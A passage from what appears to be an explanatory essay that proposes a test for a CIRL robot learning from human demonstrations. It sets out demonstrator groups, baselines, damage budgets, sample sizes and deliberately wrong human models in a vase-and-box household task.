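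### A test that could judge the proposal

A better test could combine these features in rooms like the one with the vase. Each room would contain several breakable things and a gap the box might not fit through, so the robot would have to learn both what matters and what its actions do. θ should omit at least one thing people care about. The robot would watch demonstrations, explore for a fixed number of trips, and then work in new rooms. A hidden score would record every breakage the owner minds.

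Researchers should randomly assign human demonstrators to practise first, start without practice, or teach a robot. These groups would give roughly expert, noisy and instructive demonstrations, respectively, and a fourth set would mix all three without labels. Researchers should keep the demonstrations of people who taught badly, because a robot in a home would receive those too.

How the groups compare on an equal budget depends on whether the budget counts only steps or also broken vases. Suppose each group has 120 steps, enough for 20 expert trips of 6 steps or 15 instructive trips of 8 steps. The woman who breaks the vase on one trip in three averages 5.33 steps, so she can make 22 trips, but she breaks about seven vases. If each broken vase also uses up 10 steps of the budget, she can make only about 14 trips. Counting only time would ignore the damage from careless demonstrations, so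 the test should report the comparison both ways.

Every robot should get the same demonstrations and the same number of exploratory trips. The CIRL robot needs at least two baselines, one that ignores the demonstrations and uses an impact penalty, and one that only imitates the demonstrations. Imitation will be hard to beat when the demonstrators are experts, because it copies their caution as well as their routes. Comparing the CIRL robot with an IRL robot that assumes the demonstrators are experts would show whether modelling their mistakes helps. Running the CIRL robot with and without a limit on how far it strays from the demonstrations would show whether the demonstrations make exploration safer, as the results for SAVED suggest.

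Researchers should count breakages separately during demonstrations, during exploration and afterwards, and record the share of tasks each robot finishes. The test needs about 2,300 trips per robot to distinguish reliably between one that breaks something on 2% of trips and one that does so on 1%. That many trips is feasible in simulation with recorded demonstrations. But people can't adapt to the robot in a recording, so a smaller study with live users would have to follow, as one did for AssistanceZero.

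The test should also deliberately give the robot a wrong model of people, since some small errors can do great damage. It could follow Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained an assistant with each of their eight human models and tested it with all eight. In the box example, the theory predicts that after enough trips, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 will decide that the vase is worthless if people break it more than about 26% of the time. The limit is 36% for a robot that assumes β = 0.2 and 21% for one that assumes β = 1. Testing with demonstrators whose breakage rates fall on both sides of these limits would show whether real people's mistakes produce the same sudden failure.

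The proposal would pass if the CIRL robot, given the mixed demonstrations, caused less damage than both rivals during and after exploration, finished about as many tasks, and kept its advantage when its model of people was moderately wrong. If it did better only with simulated people who fit its model, the case for using it in a home would be weak. If it caused less damage only after exploration, the demonstrations would have taught it what people value but not where it could safely experiment.

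One group of demonstrators should carry boxes that block their view of the vase. A robot with the impact penalty ought to outperform the CIRL robot there, and the size of the gap would show how much of that penalty designers should build into the CIRL robot's starting belief.
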